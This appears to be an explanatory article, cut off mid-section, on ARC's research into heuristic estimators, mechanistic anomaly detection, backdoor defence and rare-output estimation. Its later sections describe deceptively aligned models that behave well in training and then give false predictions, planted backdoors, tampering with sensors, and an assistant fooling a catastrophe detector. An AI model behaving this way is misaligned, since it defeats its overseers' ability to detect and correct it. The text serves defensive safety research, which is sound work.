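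E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

In this case, whether x is prime is connected to whether x + 2 is prime. Assuming independence, x and x + 2 have a 1/4 chance of both being odd. But whenever x is odd, x + 2 is odd too, so the true chance is 1/2 and the estimate should double. Independence also gives a 4/9 chance that neither number is a multiple of 3. But of any three consecutive values of x, one is a multiple of 3 and another makes x + 2 a multiple of 3, so the true chance is 1/3 and the estimate should shrink by a quarter. The corrections get smaller for 5, 7 and larger primes. Together, the corrections for all primes raise the first estimate by about 32%.

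The figure of 1/13.8 also applies only to numbers close to a million, and primes are more common among smaller numbers. Adding up a separate chance for each number corrects for this.

| What the estimate takes into account | Twin primes below one million |
|---|---|
| Independence only | 5,239 |
| Division by 2 | 10,478 |
| Division by 2 and 3 | 7,859 |
| Division by 2, 3 and 5 | 7,368 |
| Division by every prime | 6,917 |
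| Division by every prime, and the higher density among smaller numbers | 8,248 |
| True count | 8,169 |

The final estimate is only 1% too high, but the estimates don't improve steadily. Correcting for 2 and 3 alone gives a better answer than correcting for every prime, because two errors happen to cancel. Christiano and colleagues expected this and did not require every valid argument to improve an estimate.

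An estimate can be wrong by chance. The simple method predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, and there are four. An estimate can also be wrong because the method misses something important. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only primes that differ by 1, but the same method predicts 5,239 such pairs below one million and, with a probability of 1, infinitely many in total. The probabilities in a heuristic argument account only for errors due to chance.

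### Fermat, Euler and billiard balls

Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The proof took more than 350 years to find, but a heuristic argument for the theorem fits on a page. The argument treats being an nth power and being a sum of two nth powers as independent, and adds up the chances of a match. This gives a 2.8% chance of any solution for n = 4, 0.14% for n = 5 and 0.005% for all larger n together. Checking a modest number of small cases lowers the total chance to about 0.01%.

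The argument fails for n = 3. It predicts infinitely many solutions, but only about three among numbers up to a million, with about a 5% chance of none in that range. In fact there are none. The argument does not account for a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. More careful analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the estimated probability that a solution exists drops from 1 to 0.

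Christiano and his co-authors say such a drastic reversal is unusual. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fourth power is never the sum of three other fourth powers. The heuristic argument predicts rare exceptions, and in 1988 a mathematician found one.

The method also works outside number theory. Suppose someone places 15 billiard balls at random on the left half of a frictionless table and sends each off in a random direction. Describing the balls exactly takes 60 numbers, and within seconds their joint distribution becomes very complicated. If one treats the balls as independent, it is enough to track the position and velocity of a typical ball, which takes four numbers. After 20 seconds, the estimated chance that most of the balls are on the left is almost exactly 50%. The estimate leaves out the tiny chance that every ball started moving almost straight up or down the table, in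 which case they might all stay on the left.

### An estimator in place of a proof checker

A proof checker is a program that takes a mathematical statement and a supposed proof and determines whether the proof is valid. It gives no verdict on the statement until someone supplies a valid proof. Christiano and colleagues wanted a similar program for heuristic arguments, which they called a heuristic estimator. It takes a precisely defined quantity X and a set of arguments π, and returns a best guess of X's value, which ARC now writes as G(X|π). It returns a guess even with no arguments, and further arguments can always change the guess. Like a proof checker, it does not look for arguments itself.

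ARC later illustrated this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the 20 square roots from √101 to √120. Before anyone has calculated a root, the sensible guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 90. An argument might consist of calculating one root. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The sixth digit of √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. Given all 20 calculations, the estimator should return the exact sum, 78.

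The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a known number is that number |
| Linearity | G(aX + bY\|π) = a·G(X\|π) + b·G(Y\|π) |
| Respect for proofs | If π includes a suitable version of a proof that X is at least 0, the estimate is never negative, whatever else π includes |
| Irrelevant arguments | Adding an argument that has no bearing on X changes nothing |
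| Repetition and order | Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing |
| Presumption of independence | If π gives no reason to think X and Y are related, G(XY\|π) = G(X\|π) × G(Y\|π) |

The first two are the basic rules for averages and stop estimates from contradicting each other. The third makes heuristic arguments at least as powerful as proofs. The fourth and sixth are still informal, because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think two things are related.

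Christiano and colleagues also wanted an estimator that had received a good argument to resist bad ones. For example, once it has a precise version of the twin-prime argument, its estimate should stay close to the accepted value even if someone adds arguments designed to mislead it. This is a reasonable test for twin primes because a genuine argument for a very different density would be a major discovery in number theory. An estimator could pass the test on any fixed list of problems by storing the answers, so the researchers planned to keep some problems secret.

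### Two gates with a shared input

Christiano and colleagues proposed testing estimators on circuits, to have something simpler than number theory to work on. A circuit takes bits, each 0 or 1, and combines them through gates. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate how often the circuit outputs 1 when its input bits are random.

Suppose x, y and z are fair bits, gate A computes (x and y), gate B computes (x and z), and the final gate computes (A and B). A and B are each 1 with probability 1/4, so treating them as independent gives a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 that both are 1. But A and B share the input x, and they are both 1 exactly when all three bits are 1, which has probability 1/8.

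An argument for this circuit could be that two of its gates share an input. A good estimator would return 1/16 without this argument and 1/8 with it, and in neither case would it run the circuit on any input. With three bits, one could try all eight inputs, but a circuit with 300 bits has more than 10⁹⁰ possible inputs. The paper's own example is a slightly larger circuit in which two gates also share an input. Assuming independence gives a probability of 30/64, or about 47%, while the true probability is 25%.

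### Propagating means and covariances

Mean propagation applies the presumption of independence to every gate. It goes through the circuit in order and estimates each gate's mean, or average output, from the means of its inputs. For an AND gate, it multiplies the input means, which gives the first estimate of 1/16.

Covariance propagation also keeps track of how pairs of values vary together. The covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], which is zero if they are independent. Since an AND gate multiplies its two input bits, covariance propagation needs only these two rules for the example:

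E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

Cov(XY, W) ≈ Cov(X, W)E[Y] + E[X]Cov(Y, W)

The first rule is exact, but the second is a guess because the answer depends on how three values vary together, and the method tracks only pairs. The method therefore assumes that the three values are jointly normal, meaning that they follow a bell-shaped distribution that means and covariances describe completely.

For the circuit above, each input bit has a mean of 1/2, and the covariance of x with itself is 1/4. The calculation then runs:

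Cov(A, x) = 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8

Cov(A, B) = 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16

E[AB] = 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/16 = 1/8

This is the right answer, and nobody had to tell the program that A and B share an input. But tracking every pair in a circuit with a million gates requires storing about half a trillion covariances. An argument can therefore be a list of the pairs worth tracking, and the program sets all other covariances to zero. In the example, the list would be x with itself, A with x, and A with B. If two people supply different arguments, the program merges their lists.

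The same idea works on neural networks, one layer at a time. The means and covariances of a layer's weighted sums follow exactly from those of its inputs. The layer then replaces negative sums with zero, so the results are no longer normally distributed. Covariance propagation calculates their means and covariances but still treats them as normal for the next layer.

Suppose h is a normally distributed input with mean 0 and variance 1. Unit u outputs h when h is positive and 0 otherwise, while unit v outputs −h when h is negative and 0 otherwise. Each has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. The next layer computes u − v and replaces negative results with zero. Treating u and v as independent gives an estimated average output of 0.33. But u and v are never both positive, so their covariance is −0.16. Including this covariance raises the estimate to 0.40, which is correct.

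If the next layer computes u + v instead, covariance propagation gives 0.82, above the true average of 0.80. The sum u + v is never negative, but a normal variable with the same mean and variance would be negative about 9% of the time. Errors like this can build up over many layers.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that covariance propagation often gave much more reasonable estimates than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow networks. They gave no figures, and noted that one can easily construct circuits on which covariance propagation does worse than no estimate.

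### Which candidates met which properties

None of the estimators that Christiano and his co-authors considered had all six properties. The simplest takes proofs as its arguments and returns the midpoint between the highest proven lower bound and the lowest proven upper bound. It respects proofs but is not linear. Suppose A and B are bits with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything about them beyond the fact that each is 0 or 1. Their product AB must also be 0 or 1, so the estimator returns 1/2, although presuming independence would give 1/4. It also returns 1/2 for each of the other three combinations of A and B. Exactly one of the four combinations must hold, so the estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

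Their best candidate was cumulant propagation, which extends covariance propagation to interactions among three or more values. It has every property on the list except respect for proofs, because it can return a negative estimate for a square. The problem already appears with covariances. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, and so do Y and Z. Nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, so the program sets it to zero. Then

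E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 2·Cov(X, Z) = −1.2

But a square is never negative. X and Z both follow Y closely, so their covariance can't be near zero. A better guess is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the estimate 0.42.

For covariances, tracking every pair always fixes this, and although it takes longer, it is still practical. For interactions among more values, Christiano and colleagues knew of no fix that avoided an exponential increase in running time. Replacing each negative estimate of a square with zero would discard whatever the program had computed about the quantity, and the simple version of this fix breaks linearity.

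They could not find an efficient program that combined linearity with respect for proofs and still used partial information. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman's doctoral thesis, returned to linearity and respect for proofs in true-or-false circuits.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added another requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. After someone has calculated the digit for √101, the estimate of the sum is 90.5. The best guess about what the estimate will be after the next calculation should then also be 90.5, because any expected change should already be part of the current estimate. In symbols,

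G(Y − G(Y|π) | π) = 0

ARC saw drawbacks in a definition that applies the estimator to its own output. The researchers instead tried requiring that the estimator's errors average to zero over a given collection of problems. They had difficulty with this version on two test problems, even with a few simple arguments. They rejected it too and left open how to state the requirement.

### Cherry-picked arguments

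A valid proof is equally good whoever supplies it, but someone can skew a heuristic estimate by choosing which arguments to present. In the square-root example, nine of the 20 digits are 5 or higher. Presenting only those nine calculations, all of them correct, raises the estimate from the original guess of 90 to 109.5, which is further from the true sum of 78. Presenting only the other 11 lowers it to 58.5.

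Presenting all 20 calculations solves the problem here, but an estimator for a large network could never receive every relevant argument. Christiano and colleagues also described infinite sums for which the estimate never settles, because there are always more one-sided arguments to add. Having two opponents take turns presenting arguments, as in debate, doesn't solve this. If a third of the terms are +2 and the rest are −1, each argument for a high total moves the estimate twice as far as an argument for a low one, so the estimate can grow without limit even though the true sum is finite. Even with a proof that the quantity lies between −1 and 1, the estimate can swing between those limits forever.

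An ideal reasoner would also consider how someone selected the arguments, but a heuristic estimator does not receive that information. Christiano and his co-authors replied that its estimates can still be reasonable when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments, and that the problem seemed limited to badly behaved quantities. They acknowledged that if a subtler form of cherry-picking affected quantities in general, it would "call into question the entire project". This matters for ARC because a search for arguments about a neural network may favour those that make the network look safe, even if nobody intends this.

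### Why ARC wanted this for neural networks

ARC announced the paper in a short post with the same title, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, and described the problem there as central to its approach to ELK at the time. It is hard to tell from running a network on examples how likely a very rare failure is, or whether the network has given a normal answer for an unusual reason, such as the fake screen in the vault.

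Sampling may show that a network behaves well without showing why. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, it probably outputs 1 on nearly all of them, and this is stronger evidence than any heuristic argument could provide. But the same test would support the same conclusion about a circuit scrambled beyond recognition. Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted estimators that work forwards from the structure of a computation instead of generalising from samples. In an interview with Filan (2023), Xu said that by "mechanism" he meant something close to a heuristic argument, one that makes it obvious why a system behaved as it did in training.

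Proofs also reveal structure, but they have to rule out every exception, while a heuristic argument only has to account for the patterns that someone has found. With a large enough billiard table, proving that the 50% estimate is accurate might require proving that the balls never arrange themselves into something like a living organism. Christiano and colleagues did not think there was good reason to expect proofs even for very simple properties of very small networks.

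Interpretability research tolerates uncertainty, but it usually aims for explanations that people can understand, and some of what a network does may have no such explanation. A heuristic argument could be as long and unreadable as the network itself, because a program would evaluate it. ARC hoped this would make heuristic arguments easier to find than proofs or complete human-readable explanations. That is plausible for proofs, which must meet a stricter standard, but less clear for human-readable explanations, which people can use without knowing any formal rules for what counts as an explanation.

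### No formal language for heuristic arguments

Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments without writing down general rules for them, and there may be no such rules. In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed treating the primes as a random set that includes each number x with probability 1/ln x. His model supports many conjectures, but it applies only to some questions about primes, and mathematicians rely on judgement to decide which. It also needs corrections, such as raising the expected number of twin primes by 32%. Someone free to correct the model with any proven fact about the primes could make it support any conclusion.

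Other researchers have developed methods for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, including MIRI's logical induction. Christiano and colleagues objected that these methods mainly learn from experience. Such a method might come to give weight to heuristic arguments after many of them had succeeded, but it would not raise the probability of the twin-prime conjecture when given the heuristic argument for it.

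Christiano and his co-authors did not claim to have a formal language either. They replied that hardly anyone had looked for one, and that proof was also informal until logicians formalised it, which greatly affected mathematics and computer science. They suggested starting with circuits because simple true-or-false statements need less logical machinery than statements about all numbers. They thought that if nobody could find coherent estimates for circuits, anyone was unlikely to find them for more complicated arguments.

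Christiano and colleagues also pointed to how often heuristic arguments succeed. From a sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, they estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They also thought mathematicians had eventually explained most of the well-studied patterns first found in data. In 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Decades later, mathematicians found a heuristic explanation. Primes and their powers together should split evenly between the two remainders, but the square of an odd prime always leaves 1, so the primes themselves should leave 3 more often. They took this record as a sign that explanations follow general principles, an idea that ARC later developed into its no-coincidence principle.

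This is reasonable evidence that heuristic arguments work, but weaker evidence that they follow rules short enough to write down. Christiano and his co-authors judged for themselves which arguments were convincing, and warned that without a formal definition they could not rule out bias. Number theory may also be unusually suited to such arguments, and trained neural networks have little in common with prime numbers. Mathematicians may agree about which arguments are good because of many separate judgements. Christiano and his co-authors concede that a neural network might learn to imitate those judgements, but ARC would then have to trust another system whose reasoning it could not explain.

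ARC has still not found the formal language. In a later research overview, its unsolved subproblems still included what properties an explanation should satisfy, what form it should take and how to deal with cherry-picking. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes explanations of neural networks as written in "some kind of formal language" but does not specify one.

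## Detecting good behaviour produced for the wrong reasons, 2022 to 2024

In late 2022 ARC had no formal language for heuristic arguments, but it already wanted to use them to explain why a model's predictions look good during training. With such an explanation, researchers could check whether it also accounts for each new prediction. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* calls this approach mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). It developed from the idea ARC was most excited about in its ELK report, which was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent.

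### The usual reason

In the vault example, the developer starts with many cases in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. The predictor's output in these cases has a specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond, cameras at different angles agree, and the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next. ARC wants an explanation of how the predictor's weights produce this pattern. If the predictor models light and atoms, the explanation might be that the diamond's atoms keep their arrangement, so they reflect light the same way in every frame.

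Suppose the planner proposes to lock the door before a thief arrives. In the predictor's model, the atoms stay where they are, so the usual explanation accounts for the footage and the owner can accept the plan. With the fake-screen plan, the light no longer comes from the diamond, so the usual explanation fails and the owner can reject the plan without understanding the trick or having seen one like it.

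Even an atom-by-atom replica would fail the test. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, but here someone removed them all and carefully put others in the same positions.

MAD differs from detecting unusual inputs, since a model can process an unusual input normally or use an abnormal mechanism on an input that looks ordinary. It also differs from training a probe to distinguish between two reasons for a behaviour. *MAD Agenda*, a set of notes by a researcher outside ARC, explains that such a probe needs labelled examples of both reasons, which are unavailable for a trick that has never occurred.

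### False alarms

A real predictor would have many reasons for expecting to see a diamond, and a little undetected tampering might be among them. ARC therefore proposed choosing a small number ε that is larger than the share of training cases with bad reasons. The next step is to split the explanation into parts and consider every set of parts that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour. A new case passes only if all these sets account for it. With invented numbers and ε = 0.1%, a set can leave out any reasons that add up to no more than 0.1%:

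| Why the diamond appears on camera | Share of training cases | Can a set leave it out? | Result for a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | No | Accepted |
| A lock stops the thief | 9.94% | No | Accepted |
| An unusual trap stops the thief | 0.05% | Yes | Rejected |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.01% | Yes | Rejected |

Rejecting the trap is a false alarm. Lowering ε to 0.02% would prevent it, because a set could then leave out the tampering but not the trap. ARC considered such errors manageable. But the method works only if the parts behave like terms in a sum. If a set could be chosen to exclude any individual case, the method would reject every new case.

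Lowering ε does not help if no thief came during training, because the first successful defence would then look as suspicious as tampering. One early reader of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* thought that important cases would typically involve wanting to do things for unusual reasons.

ARC's first idea for solving this was to add a second sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate. In training, the camera and the plate agree because both depend on the diamond being there. They still agree for that reason if a new kind of trap saves the diamond, but if the thief tampers with both, they agree because of what he did. ARC would therefore check whether the usual reason still explains the agreement, using only sets of explanatory steps that account for each reading separately in the new case. With the trap, any such set must include the step from the trap to the safe diamond,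 and the usual link from the diamond to the two sensors then explains why they agree. With tampering, a set can include the thief's effect on each sensor but leave out the link that makes them agree. The agreement is then unexplained, so the owner rejects the plan. ARC put this idea on hold until it knew more about how explanations would work.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubted that anyone could set the boundary between usual and unusual reasons in the right place. In his 2025 series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he imagines a thief who sends a swarm of tiny robots to carry off the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place. Because no such robots appeared in training, Matolcsi found it hard to believe that a method would count this defence as the usual reason for the diamond being in place and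 still count tampering as unusual.

Matolcsi expected false alarms whenever a thief used a slightly different drill, while his colleagues expected them only in outlandish cases. He also questioned whether this disagreement was meaningful, because nobody had anything close to a working algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

By then ARC had another proposal, which relied on the fact that half-finished tampering can be detected. Suppose the developer deletes half of the AI's actions from a plan and uses the predictor to see what the cameras would show. If the plan involved no tampering, the diamond may now be gone, but the cameras will all show the same thing. If the plan was to tamper with two cameras, one may show a diamond and the other an empty vault.

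Matolcsi thought this was clever but saw several difficulties. A plan with 20 actions has over a million subsets to check, although he expected an efficient search to help. The AI could also hire people to do the tampering. Deleting the order to hire them would prevent the tampering altogether, so the cameras would never disagree. And if a thief is tampering with the cameras while the AI defends them, deleting half of the AI's actions leaves some cameras undefended, so the honest plan looks dishonest.

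ARC acknowledged the last problem but had no solution. For the case of the hired people, it hoped to delete parts of the explanation for the footage instead of parts of the plan. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An honest defence also relies on facts such as gravity staying constant, and he could not say whether deleting that fact would make the footage inconsistent. He said he might have misunderstood the proposal.

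An ARC researcher replied that false alarms were among the objections that worried him most, though Christiano still thought ARC could resolve them. The researcher thought the best case for the research did not depend on this plan. He argued that a formal framework for heuristic arguments that worked on neural networks would probably be useful for something, and that MAD was partly a way to test and refine it. This is a fair defence of the wider research, but it does not answer the objection to MAD.

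### Deceptive alignment and safe distillation

ARC hoped that MAD would also catch a deceptively aligned model when it stopped behaving well. Suppose a model trained to predict videos has the hidden goal of producing as many paperclips as possible. During training it predicts accurately, because it would not survive otherwise. Its outputs vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to be honest stays the same. Once deployed, it gives false predictions that help robots rebel. The same parts of the network may be active, but the outputs now vary with the model's strategy.

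If the developer can detect this change, she can shut the model down and retrain it on the case that revealed it. False alarms are less of a problem here than in the vault, since people can examine each flagged case. ARC conceded that this approach may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can judge the flagged case.

Matolcsi questioned whether the reason changes at all. A power-seeking model behaves well in training and betrays people later because both help it gain power, so on a broad description it does both for the usual reason. A narrower description would separate the two but might bring back the false alarms. ARC's answer depends on explanations detailed enough to distinguish honest calculation from strategy, which nobody has yet produced.

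ARC often worked on an easier variant called safe distillation, which it lists alongside MAD as a possible application of heuristic estimation. Safe distillation applies when a formal specification, such as a slow but trusted model T, defines what the model should do. The developer trains a faster model, U, to match T's answers, but U might be deceptively aligned. The task is to detect when U departs from what T would have done, without running T and using about as much computation as U. This removes the confusion about harmless novelty, because an unusual defence is acceptable if T would have chosen it too.

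It is less clear how to use T. Researchers at ARC had a vague plan to match parts of U's computation with parts of T's. In Matolcsi's example, U is a strong chess program and T is an exhaustive search through every possible continuation of the game. The two often choose the same move, but he could not imagine matching U's activations with steps in the search. Even with a perfect definition of an anomaly, ARC would still have to explain why two very different computations usually agree.

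### The backdoor game

A more precise version of the problem comes from computer security, where a backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret trigger input and almost normally otherwise. ARC saw backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which the trigger is any sign that training is over. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* recounts that cryptographers had already shown how to plant backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect by inspecting the model alone. But a defender might still recognise the trigger when it arrives.

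Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned this into a game played with a class of functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance selects the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
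4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and has to tell which. She can see the complete function.

The random trigger makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the trigger, he could take any two functions that differ on one input and use either as the original, so the defender could not tell which was the original.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

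max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every combination of 0s and 1s. Rules of the form "output 1 if x is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single input either answer, but no such rule outputs 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger.

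Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and ε is one in a million. The defender trains many new functions, each on a fresh sample of 200,000 inputs labelled by the function she received. Each sample has less than a 20% chance of containing an input whose answer the backdoor changed, so most of the new functions approximate the original. She then takes a majority vote of the new functions on the suspicious input. If the result differs from the output of the function she received, she concludes that the input is the trigger. With enough votes, she wins at least 99.8% of the time.

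If the VC dimension is a million, the defender can only guess. The attacker picks a million inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, starts with a random pattern, and flips the answer for the trigger. The result is also a random pattern, so the defender cannot tell that an answer was flipped.

The first case seems encouraging for defending against deceptive alignment, since a model that misbehaved too often would be caught in training. But ARC doubted that the voting defence would transfer. The defence works because the trigger is random and will probably be missing from the samples, whereas a deceptively aligned model decides when to misbehave by careful reasoning. Training new models from scratch could also produce deception again, for the same reasons as before.

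### Looking at the mechanism

The voting defence can be far too slow. Christiano and colleagues proved that if an algorithm can learn a class of functions efficiently, a defender can also protect that class efficiently. The reverse does not always hold, and decision trees show how a defender can protect a class without learning it.

A decision tree tests one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives its output. A random input has a 1/1,024 chance of reaching a given leaf ten tests deep. Suppose a tree has 20 leaves and ε is again one in a million. If the trigger reached a leaf in fewer than ten tests in both the original and the backdoored tree, the two trees would disagree on more than one input in a million. The trigger must therefore go at least ten tests deep in at least one of them. A random input goes that deep in the original tree at most 2% of the time, so the defender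 can reject any input that goes that deep and rarely be wrong.

The defender doesn't have to run the tree on any other input, because the way the tree reaches its answer reveals the trigger. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic, and ARC treats them as the counterpart of heuristic explanations in the backdoor analogy.

Other kinds of functions can hide a backdoor better. Thomas Read found a formula built from AND and OR gates that differs from a much simpler one on a single input. With 30 input bits, that is about one input in a billion, yet every possible combination of inputs to each gate occurs at least one time in eight. A defender who looks for rare combinations at individual gates will therefore find nothing. But rewriting the formula in a more direct form produces a part that outputs 1 on only about one in half a billion random inputs.

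### Obfuscation, and why ARC wants to watch training

The defender can't always find such a rewriting. Cryptographers have designed obfuscators, which rewrite programs without changing their behaviour. If two programs behave the same way, nobody can feasibly tell their obfuscated versions apart. Christiano and colleagues used this to prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for all circuits.

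The original function contains a secret key, which it uses to compute a random-looking bit for each input. To plant the backdoor, the attacker replaces the key with a damaged copy that works for every input except the trigger and reveals nothing about the trigger's correct bit. He then stores the wrong bit for the trigger in the program. He obfuscates both the original and the backdoored program.

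The proof compares the original and backdoored programs with a third program, which contains the damaged key and the right bit. This third program behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from the backdoored program only in the stored bit, and someone with only the damaged key can't tell whether that bit is right. The defender therefore can't feasibly do much better than guessing when she tries to tell the original from the backdoored program, even though the trigger is random, which is supposed to help her.

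Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce this exact construction, but ARC still took the result seriously because trained networks are already hard to understand and might be obfuscated in a looser sense. The defender could use the original key to compute the right bit for the trigger and see at once that the program gives the wrong one. ARC hopes that information from training could help in a similar way. Developers have the training data and can observe every change to the weights, so they might be able to build the explanation while they train the model.

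By 2026 this had become central to ARC's plans. In ARC's June overview, Winer considers a model that has learned a scientific fact people do not know, for instance that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer. Extracting everything a model has learned after training is finished may be infeasible. If each fact were added to the explanation as the model learned it, an estimate of the danger could account for the fact even if nobody had thought to look for it.

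The theorem is a good reason not to rely on the finished weights alone in the worst case, but it is much weaker support for the idea that watching training is enough. In the proof, one short key is all the extra information needed, whereas a training run leaves an enormous record, and nobody has shown which parts of it an explanation would need.

### Experiments and the state of the idea

ARC suggested tests that other researchers could run on existing models. In one, a character in a story screams, and the method has to determine whether the model represents the character as scared or excited. In another, two moving objects in the Game of Life set off a pair of sensors at the times a single object would, and the method has to detect the coincidence.

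Researchers at EleutherAI tried to detect anomalies in language models with methods that estimate how much different parts of a network contribute to its output. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these methods consistently beat simpler ones that use only activations. Detection improved when the researchers judged whole batches of inputs together, and it worked very well on many tasks but not all. They also found it fairly easy to detect images designed to fool a classifier, but did not test whether someone could design images that also fool the detector.

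*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested many detectors on models like Mallen and colleagues' quirky ones. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. These methods might be good enough where a missed anomaly does little harm. The detectors did not use heuristic explanations, so their failures are not direct evidence against ARC's proposal, but they show that telling mechanisms apart is already hard in models far simpler than the ones ARC worries about.

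ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the plan into three parts: formalising explanations, finding them, and checking whether a particular output arises because of a given explanation. It predicted significant progress on the first and third within six months, and identified finding explanations as the main technical risk. In June 2026, Winer wrote that nobody had managed to turn mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He could not say how it would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could either. He lists it as an optional part of the agenda, though he thinks it would solve deceptive alignment if it worked. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic about the idea, but they have mostly set it aside while they try to understand why models achieve a low loss.

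## Estimating the probability of rare outputs, 2024

ARC also wanted to use its explanations for low probability estimation (LPE), the task of estimating how often a model produces an output too rare to turn up in tests. Unlike mechanistic anomaly detection, LPE can be defined precisely in mathematical terms, and its estimates can be compared with a correct answer. ARC hoped to calculate these probabilities from a network's structure, without first finding an input that triggers the output.

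David Matolcsi gives an example in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), another post in his series on ARC's agenda. A developer can test a model on only 10,000 inputs and sees no catastrophe. The true rate might be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. Even at the higher rate, the test had only about a 10% chance of catching anything, so the developer cannot tell which rate is correct. If the model then answers a billion queries a day, the higher rate would mean 10,000 catastrophes a day, and the lower rate about one every three years.

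The rate can also rise after release if users search for inputs that make the model misbehave, or if a deceptively aligned model detects an opportunity to misbehave that it did not have before.

### Training against a catastrophe detector

ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that suggests designs for engineering projects and must never suggest one that would cause large-scale harm. A second program, the catastrophe detector, outputs 1 if a suggestion looks catastrophic and 0 otherwise. By default, the detector would be a weaker AI that people trust, given much more time than the assistant had. It could question the assistant about each part of a design, run experiments, and reject anything it did not understand. Checking every suggestion this way after release would take too many resources, so the developer would use the detector only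 in training.

Developers usually try to prevent rare failures through adversarial training. A red team searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developer trains the model on them until it stops. This doesn't help if the red team finds no such inputs. In ARC's scheme, the red team only has to describe a distribution D, a way of generating random inputs, that might occasionally produce a bad one. If M is the assistant and C is the detector, the developer estimates

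P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

and trains M to lower the estimate. The red team then looks for a distribution on which the estimate is higher.

In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) described a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. A red team could forge newspapers from 2032, but the model might detect a mistake, such as an implausible president. Instead, the team could randomise the president's name and other details, in the hope that some combination would be convincing. An estimator might identify three neurons that each check one detail, and determine that the model would misbehave if all three fired at once, without anyone having to find the convincing combination.

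This scheme can fail if the assistant fools the detector. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of being caught is enough in principle, since it would raise the estimate. But if the assistant knows of a harmful action that the detector can never recognise, it can take that action while the estimate stays at zero. The detector might also reject some harmless designs. If honest models trigger these false alarms more often than deceptive models are caught, the estimate cannot distinguish between them. ARC hoped to make the detector harder to fool with mechanistic anomaly detection, which it has since mostly set aside.

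The scheme also requires estimating an average that is far too small to measure by sampling. ARC thought it was more likely to fail at this than at finding a useful detector, so it concentrated on the estimate. Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when a design has all of 20 features, each of which occurs in 1% of designs. If the features are independent, the probability of an alarm is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if a single cause produces all 20 together, the probability is 1%. A good estimator would have to find such shared causes.

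One candidate was the covariance propagation from ARC's 2022 paper, applied to the assistant and detector as one large network. ARC considered any such layer-by-layer method fundamentally flawed because it discards information about how the network computed each value. Suppose one layer computes a complicated bit that is 1 for half of all inputs, and the next layer computes the same bit again and checks whether the two match. They always match, but the method may treat them as independent and estimate that they match half the time.

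### The 2024 experiment

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* announced what ARC called its first empirical paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton compared several estimation methods on three small transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, with one, two and four layers. For each input, a network gives every one of 48,262 tokens a score, called a logit, and outputs the token with the highest score. Wu and Hilton picked a target token to stand in for a catastrophe and asked how often the network would output it for random inputs.

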